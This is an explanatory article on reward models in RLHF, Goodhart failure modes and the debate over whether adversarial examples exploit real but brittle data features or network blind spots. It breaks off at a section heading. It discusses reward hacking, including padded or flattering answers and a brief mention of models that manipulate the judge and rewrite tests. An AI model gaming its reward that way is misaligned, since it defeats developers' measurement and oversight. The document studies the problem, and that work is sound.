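# Predictive but brittle features in reward models, and regressional and extremal Goodhart failure

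## Reward models and the ways a proxy fails

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Chatbot developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. People can compare tens of thousands of pairs of responses, but they cannot grade every response a chatbot produces during training. So developers train the reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

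The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want, which is the *true value* of a response. At first, higher scores usually mean better answers. If developers keep training for higher scores, they start to get bad answers that score very well, such as ones that are padded, flattering, or supported by invented reasoning. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it in training that uses human feedback, judgments from another AI model, or automatic checks such as unit tests for code. When the reward model was trained on comparisons, researchers can check whether the pattern behind an exploit was in that data.

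### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and recommended checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. The label does not show which of these qualities led to the preference.

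To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses.

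Training consists of choosing the network's parameters so that these predicted probabilities fit the labels. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the network scores the preferred response three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores it three points below. Any property of the text that helps predict which response the judges preferred can lower the average loss, whether or not the judges cared about that property.

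In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built an early large-scale reward model to train a model to write good summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result on human choices between two summaries. They released 64,832 such comparisons. The labels were noisy even though the team trained its labelers closely. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a reward model that matched every label would have learned a good deal of noise.

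The added layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network extracts from the text. A model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features. Liu and colleagues point out that if the features stay fixed, fitting the score becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two responses' features. In practice, developers train the features along with the layer's weights.

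### Pushing the score up

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and in this setting researchers call it a policy. The base policy is the model before optimization. The preference pairs used to train the reward model usually come from the base policy's outputs, so the reward model is most accurate on similar text.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It leaves the policy unchanged but takes n times the computation for each answer. It works surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, where best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

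Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often one named proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the quantity to maximize for a response y to a prompt x is

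R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training. The second reason amounts to an admission that nobody should trust the score far from home.

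In theory, this problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's base probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. When β is 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival by about 7.4. A strange response that started out a million times less likely than an ordinary one would need a lead of almost seven points to become equally likely. A large enough error in the score can therefore outweigh the penalty on strange responses.

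Averaged over the new policy's own responses, the logarithm in the penalty is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the two policies:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from those of the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.7) in probability. Keeping only the top 1% of responses by score makes each of them 100 times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

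Best-of-n does something close to keeping the top 1/n of responses, so one would guess a divergence of log n. The usual formula is a little lower, because the cut isn't sharp and the best of n draws sometimes falls below the top 1/n:

KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 1000, the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original policy is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Because the divergence grows logarithmically with n, increasing it further takes many more samples. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats by reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

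Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. However large n gets, the good output can at most double in probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when no single response is likely to appear twice among the n draws, which is usually true of long answers but often not of one-word answers.

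KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization pressure on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, and that drift still increases the divergence.

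### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because human labels cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimized against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

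This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a blog post that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The standard examples come from basketball, with height as the proxy and skill at the game as the true value.

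In *regressional* Goodhart failure, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error, so true value rises less than the proxy does. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse.

In *extremal* Goodhart failure, selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy was seen to work, and the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. *What is Extremal Goodhart?* gives the example of the tallest person in history, who had a pituitary disorder and difficulty walking.

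In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the true value but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy directly doesn't raise the true value. *What is Goodhart's law?* gives the example of a coach who puts the players on stilts to make them taller.

*Adversarial* Goodhart: someone with other goals manipulates the proxy. A recruit who knows that the coach picks by height can lie about it.

The four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at different strengths of optimization. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) place regressional failure first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial failure. They compare the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). Extremal failure is harder to predict because there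 may be no sign of it under mild optimization.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures, whereas causal failure requires an intervention. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the base policy would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, but a policy that has learned to add a paragraph of filler to every answer looks much more like an intervention, as in the example of the coach with the stilts.

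*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that Goodhart's law was not about regressional failure. Suppose taller players are better on average, even among the very tall. Height was a decent but imperfect measure before the coach started to use it, and it is just as good a measure among the very tall. The post would reserve the law's name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. It also finds "adversarial" too broad, because the label covers both a program that tampers with its own reward signal and executives who inflate their company's earnings to collect bonuses. The adversarial category also depends on agents and their aims, while the regressional and extremal categories are statistical.

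The objection to the word "regressional" seems right. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, and Manheim replied under the post that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. The regressional category is still useful for reward models because it predicts a different curve. In its simplest model, true value keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score suggests. The gold score in the experiments of Gao and colleagues rose and then fell, so either the errors did not fit that simple model or there was another kind of failure. Gao and colleagues mainly suspected extremal failure. They ruled out adversarial failure because they judged the language models of 2022 too weak for it. That is no longer a safe assumption, because Wang and colleagues list models that manipulate the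 judge and rewrite the tests.

### The puzzle of long answers

This leaves open where a reward model's mistakes come from. Researchers on image classifiers have argued for years over a similar question about adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained network gets it wrong. For instance, the network might label a photograph "dog" when it still plainly shows a cat. One possible explanation is a defect in the particular network. Another is that the alteration exploits patterns that really do predict the label in the training images.

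Length raises the same question for reward models. Stiennon and colleagues noticed early that it was confounded with quality in their human judgments. Their optimized models wrote longer summaries, and people preferred those summaries to the human-written ones. Correcting for length reduced this preference by about five percentage points, though people still chose the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length probably deserved some of the credit, because the ratings improved most for coverage, which measures how much of the post's important information a summary contains, and a longer summary has room for more. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues found that optimized policies gave very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

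A developer watching the training run would see answers get longer and the score go up in each of the following cases. In the regressional case, longer answers keep getting better, but the score overstates the improvement. In the extremal case, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with length, extra length helps throughout the range that the judges saw and stops helping beyond it. They also use length to illustrate the causal case, in which informative answers happen to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then supply the length without the information. Finally, the preference pairs may contain no link between length and quality, and the network may instead have a blind spot, a region of text that it scores wrongly for no reason one could find in its data.

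## Evidence from image classifiers that adversarial examples use real patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples arise because ordinary image collections contain patterns that people can't see, that really do predict the label, and that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns because they help it classify images, and an attacker can then reverse them to make it misclassify. For several years after adversarial examples were discovered, most researchers had treated them as aberrations, usually attributed to overfitting (learning accidents of the training set that don't hold elsewhere) or to the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. On that earlier view, better training should eliminate them.

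### Useful features and robust features

The definitions assume a two-class problem, say cats and dogs, where the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number. "Furriness" could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that nobody has a word for. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. They call a feature ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

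E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The product is positive whenever the feature points to the correct class. The second definition adds an attacker, who may make a small change δ to each image and picks the worst one available. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where "inf" (infimum) stands for the lowest value that the attacker can reach. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ of zero or more. In other words, it predicts the label in the data, but the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

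*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the robust usefulness of a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixels, equals its ordinary usefulness minus the distance that the attacker can move the feature's value. A feature with a usefulness of 0.3 has a robust usefulness of −0.2 if the attacker can move its value by 0.5, but 0.25 if the attacker can move it by only 0.05.

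Ordinary training does not favor the second feature over the first, because both predict the label equally well on unaltered images. Adversarial training favors the second because it computes the loss on the worst allowed alteration of each image, so a feature that the attacker can reverse no longer helps reduce the loss.

### Taking the brittle patterns out of the training set

If brittle patterns in the data cause the problem, then removing them should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network adversarially so that it relied mostly on robust features. Then they took a training image, say of a frog, and a second image picked at random. They adjusted the second image's pixels over a thousand steps until the robust network's internal features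 matched those for the frog, and labeled the result "frog". Because the second image was picked at random, any brittle patterns left over from it had no connection with that label.

They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the resulting images in the ordinary way, and tested it on real photographs. For comparison, they built another set the same way but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. The attack size ε is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

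| Training method and data | Unaltered images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robustified" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, comparison images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Under the weaker attack, changing only the training data raised accuracy from about 4% to 48%, so the training method and the network's design can't fully explain the weakness.

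The gain is smaller under other attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an attack that could change every color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network trained on robustified images scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks still seemed to exploit patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the network had again found brittle features in images that supposedly lacked them, because robust features can be built from brittle ones.

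### A training set that looks mislabeled

The second construction keeps the brittle patterns and makes everything else useless for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they picked a wrong class, altered the pixels slightly until the network assigned the image to that class, and gave the image that class as its label. To a person, the resulting set is full of mistakes, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "deer". The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

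In one version of the experiment, the target class was random, so the visible content of an image had almost nothing to do with its label. In the other, the target was the next class on the list, so every cat image was labeled "deer". The second version is harsher, because a network that learns what cats look like will classify real cats as deer and fail the test.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
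|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in nine animal groups. Guessing would score 10% on the first collection and about 11% on the second, so all of these networks learned patterns that hold in real photographs, even though their training images look wrongly labeled. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, a new network trained on the altered images would have learned those quirks and done no better than guessing on real photographs.

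A control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues also made the shifted-label alterations against an adversarially trained network, which uses few brittle features that the alterations could flip. The new network then scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned from the visible content, so it labeled cats as deer. When the alterations were made against an ordinary network, the new network scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

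The theory also explains why adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar brittle features, so one alteration could work on all of them. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label set made with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from that set were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

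The mislabeled-set result also holds for medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label version on five collections. The new network scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested networks on tissue slides with added blur, noise and similar corruptions. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from about 89% to 25%, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 76% to 46%. The brittle patterns were real and useful on familiar images, but they became much less reliable once the images changed, even without an attacker. Brittle patterns may also mislead on familiar images, since *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

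With random labels, however, a network could do well on real photographs without using any brittle feature. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. The feature starts with no correlation with the assigned label, but the attacker nudges every image toward its label, which creates a correlation of 0.1 that the network could learn from. With swapped labels, the correlation starts at −1 and the nudge only raises it to −0.9, so a network that learned from this feature would misclassify real photographs.

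In a second comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated how much robust features leak into the training data. A simple linear classifier, restricted to ten features known to be robust, scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because a more powerful classifier might extract more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. Against 63.3%, the leak could account for more than a third of the accuracy. On the shifted-label set, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The shifted-label results are therefore the main evidence for the argument, and the medical results, which used random labels, are probably somewhat inflated.

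### Adversarial examples that are bugs

This evidence doesn't rule out adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in the network rather than real patterns. The standard way to build an adversarial example is to follow the network's gradient, which gives the direction in pixel space that raises the target class's score fastest. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran pointed out that following the gradient will naturally add real traits of the target class. An attacker who wants a network to classify a dog as an airplane might make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. A different attack could avoid such traits and find examples with no useful pattern.

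Nakkiran's attack used ten extra networks with the same design as the target but different random starting weights. At each step, it changed the image to lower the sum of two losses:

loss of the attacked network on the wrong class + average loss of the ten others on the correct class.

The first term pushes the attacked network toward predicting "airplane", and the second keeps the other ten predicting "dog". Any change that makes networks in general predict "airplane" raises the second term, so the search favors changes that work only on the attacked network. Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on newly trained networks that the search had not used.

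| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | New classifier's accuracy on correct labels | Its accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns repeat the shifted-label experiment with each kind of image. A new classifier trained on Nakkiran's images learned to label cats as deer and learned nothing useful about real photographs. So one network can have both kinds of weakness, and which kind an attacker finds depends on how they search.

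In the ordinary attack's row, the new classifier agreed with the shifted labels more often than with the correct ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. This attack limited the change to each color value separately. When Nakkiran limited the total change instead, as Ilyas and colleagues had, the new classifier scored 33.2% on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. How much a network relies on brittle patterns rather than visible ones evidently depends on the details of the attack.

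Nakkiran also built a problem with no brittle patterns. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule separates the two classes and withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its classification of almost any test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to bend its decision boundary around individual training images, which brought the boundary close to the other images too. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The weakness here came from memorizing wrong labels, which is also a hazard with preference labels.

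Nakkiran also called the definition vacuous. Adding a term that is zero on every natural image but huge right next to each one turns any robust feature into a brittle one that agrees with it on all the data. Every dataset therefore has useful non-robust features under the definition, so having them doesn't distinguish one dataset from another. Goh found a related flaw. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a brittle, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part is useful.

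Both points seem correct, and they matter because a blind spot attached to a good feature would count as a "useful non-robust feature". The evidence for real but brittle patterns therefore has to come from the experiments. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the same team as before, accepted that their framework allows Goh's mixtures but argued that the shifted-label result rules them out. An attack on a mixture would flip only its useless part. The useful part would still match the original class, so a new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and do badly on real photographs, whereas the networks in the experiment did fairly well.

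Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed features were the only cause of adversarial examples, just that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because examples based on useful patterns would remain. They also took Nakkiran's experiment as support. Its images did not transfer to other classifiers, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing. When Engstrom and colleagues added this result to their plot of transfer against learning, it fell on the trend line. The title of their paper does suggest that features are the only cause, but the two sides disagree about very little.

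### Whether the brittle patterns are "real"

A later objection is that brittle patterns are of little use except for predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images built to contain only robust or only brittle features. They used normal supervised training and three self-supervised methods, in which a network learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for brittle ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs but poorly between learning methods.

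Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training images so that a network will link it to a label. The comparison goes too far, because nobody planted the brittle features, and they predict the labels of photographs that the network has never seen. But the experiment does show that a pattern can predict the label "cat" while containing little of what makes an animal a cat.

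Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many brittle patterns are small pieces of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained networks on the shifted-label set, where only brittle features help, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done worse than guessing. The networks scored 22% to 25% on nine-class ImageNet images, about twice the rate of guessing. On most of the CIFAR-10 versions, they scored only 11% to 14%, where guessing gives 10%, so the evidence there is weak.

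### How often attackers find bugs

Nakkiran had to search for bugs on purpose. Crawford and colleagues asked how many turn up in ordinary attacks. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Then they measured how far an alteration moved this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Their score is

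distance between predictions for the original and the altered image ÷ typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes.

A score of 1 means that, by the other networks' measure, the altered cat differs from the original as much as a real deer would. A score near 0 means that it hardly differs, so the weakness probably belongs to the attacked network alone. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The last column covers sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for a solution where small changes to the network's weights do little harm. Dashes mark combinations that Crawford and colleagues do not list.

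| Largest change to a color value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – |

Weak attacks on an ordinary network often exploit bugs, but strong ones almost never do. Apparently, exploiting a bug takes a smaller change, while a larger allowance lets the attacker alter patterns that all the networks use, and the gradient favors those patterns. The share of successful attacks that count as bugs depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01, it is only 23.1% at the weakest setting. Most attacks at that setting failed, and the network still classified 66.5% of the images correctly.

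Defining a bug by its failure to transfer and then counting bugs is somewhat circular, so Crawford and colleagues ran two checks on examples they made with Nakkiran's method. First, they trained new networks on shifted-label sets. Networks trained on the non-transferring examples reached 7.8% accuracy on real labels, compared with 33.4% for those trained on ordinary adversarial examples. Second, they applied common training augmentations to the altered images, such as flips, crops, small rotations and color shifts. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the non-transferring ones returned to the correct label. A real brittle pattern survives a flip or crop about as well as an ordinary photograph does, while a blind spot usually doesn't. However, these checks used examples built to be bugs, and low-scoring examples from ordinary attacks may be more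 mixed. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

The kinds of adversarial example also respond to different remedies. SAM, which makes the network smoother, cut the share of bugs at the weakest setting by more than half. But it left the network just as exposed through the predictive patterns it learned from its data. The average change needed to alter those patterns was 0.38 with both SAM and ordinary training, and 1.61 with adversarial training.

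### Two tests for the source of an exploit

Two practical tests came out of the dispute, and both could in principle be adapted to reward models. In the *transfer test*, researchers take an exploit found against one network and try it on others trained independently for the same task. If the exploit works on them too, it probably comes from a pattern that all the networks learned from the data; if it works only on the original network, it probably comes from a blind spot.

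Separately trained networks may not be independent. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that adversarial examples transfer much more between detectors that started from the same pretrained network. These detectors may have inherited a weakness from that network that has nothing to do with the task's data. The paper also warns that a low transfer rate may only mean that the two networks are a poor match.

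Networks may also share a weakness because they compress information in similar ways. A network usually represents more features than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition, so its features overlap and activating one partly activates others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small artificial networks with controllable overlap. As the arrangement of features became more alike across networks, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The data shape that arrangement, so transfer still depends on the data, but an attack can activate features in combinations that natural data never contain.

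The *learnability test* turns the mislabeled training set into a general procedure. One collects altered inputs, labels them as the fooled network does, trains a new network on them, and measures its accuracy on unaltered data with correct labels. Accuracy above chance suggests that the alterations contain a pattern that also predicts the correct label in unaltered data. Shifted labels are safer than random ones because of the leak that Goh measured.

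Passing the test is not conclusive either. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained only on those images, unaltered and labeled with the first network's wrong answers, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. The first network's mistakes contained information about what it had learned, and the new network recovered some of it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because a network that calls a horse on grass a frog has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is true of the data. They added that labels from a trained network don't guarantee success, since Nakkiran's images also had such labels, but a network trained on them learned nothing useful.

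Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition could also explain this result, because the alterations could activate overlapping mixtures of useful features. On their account, an exploit could pass both tests even if the mixture it relies on never occurred in the training data.

A new model's failure is also hard to interpret when an exploit uses few patterns. Crawford and colleagues note that alterations may not draw on enough different features for a new network to do well on real data. An exploit of a reward model might use a single pattern, such as length, and a new model could learn very little from that pattern even if it is real.

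## How a brittle feature earns weight in a reward model

Ilyas and colleagues wrote their definitions for single images with a class label. The definitions also apply to preference pairs if we measure how much a feature differs between the two responses.

### Useful features in preference pairs

Let f(x, y) be any number computed from a prompt x and a response y, such as the word count or the value of some internal feature that nobody has a name for. Scale f so that the squared difference between the two responses in a pair averages 1. Then f is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

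E[f(x, preferred) − f(x, rejected)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the preference pairs. For a rough sense of scale, suppose one counts only which response is longer, as +1 or −1. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, the usefulness of length is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a range of 56% to 63% for open preference datasets, which gives 0.12 to 0.26.

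For robustness, someone may replace each response with an altered version from an allowed set, and picks the worst one available. The feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[lowest reachable value of f(x, preferred′) − f(x, rejected′)] ≥ γ,

where the primes mark the altered versions. As with images, a useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

### Which changes to allow

The second condition is meaningful only once the allowed set is specified. Without any restriction, a person could swap the two responses, and even "the answer is correct" would count as a brittle feature.

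Allowing only edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms or a new layout, matches the image experiments most closely. The right preference then stays the same, so any reversal counts against the feature. This is a good check of a reward model's consistency but a poor guide to the effects of training, because a policy in training can also change the meaning.

The outputs that matter for reward hacking are those the policy can reach. These are whole new responses, and how strange they get depends on the base policy, the penalty for drifting from it and the length of training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for such outputs. The search finds responses that a reward model scores above ordinary ones, although a measure computed from two reward models marks them as unfamiliar and probably poor. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) finds failures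 by steering the text as a language model generates it. This method produces examples of failures but does not explain them. Failures among reachable outputs are generally hard to explain because these outputs differ from ordinary responses in many ways at once.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can't determine what a policy will reach. Their construction fixes the reward model, the correction for one of its biases and the test set, and varies only the base policy. The test scores are identical in every case, but the outcomes range from a clean improvement to a loss of true value.

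They also trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Without the penalty, the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions stayed where they were before training. At the strongest penalty, average responses fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the penalty pushed the model toward another brittle feature, stated confidence. Confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy fell from 56% to 41%.

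The third option is to change one feature directly and hold everything else fixed, which produces a counterfactual pair. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the goal as making the score independent of anything that has no effect on true value. For example, the score of a solution to a mathematics problem should not change if the solution gets longer but no better.

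RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, contains each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A correct answer in a plain style can therefore be compared with a wrong answer in an elaborate one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained an ordinary reward model that chose the better response 87.6% of the time when style favored it, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when style favored the worse response. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing.

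It is rarely possible to change only one feature of a text. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks, whose number can't exceed the length of the response. Shortening an answer may also remove details that some readers wanted. Still, changing one feature at a time is probably the best way to find out why a reachable output scores well.

Whether a feature counts as brittle can depend on which changes to a response are allowed. Length might stay predictive under a light paraphrase, which adds only a few words, but not under a policy that can write three times as much.

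### What the image definition loses

A small enough change to the pixels in a picture of a cat leaves it looking like a cat, so nobody has to check the label again. Text has no similar measure of edit size that guarantees the label still holds. Adding the single word "not" can reverse an answer, while a careful paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the meaning. Someone therefore has to judge the altered responses again. The original label may no longer apply at all to outputs that a policy reaches, so the useful test is whether the feature still predicts true value among those outputs.

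Someone who attacks a classifier can stop once the image crosses the boundary into the wrong class. A reward model has no such boundary, and every increase in a response's score pushes the policy further toward that response during training. The size of the score differences therefore matters as well as the ranking. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty β, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still train different policies. A brittle feature can do harm by changing the score differences, even if it reverses no preferences in a test set.

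The last difference is that preference labels may be wrong. The image experiments treat the class labels as the truth, but preference labels depend on who gives them. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which the rule "prefer neutrality over information" agreed with 58.0% of the relevant human labels in PRISM but 40.8% of those in Chatbot Arena, another collection of human votes. They also cite a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same responses giving mental health advice. The psychiatrists' agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and interviews showed that they disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks. So a feature can predict one group's labels but not another's, and it can predict labels without having much to do with true value.

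### Why the best predictor rewards length

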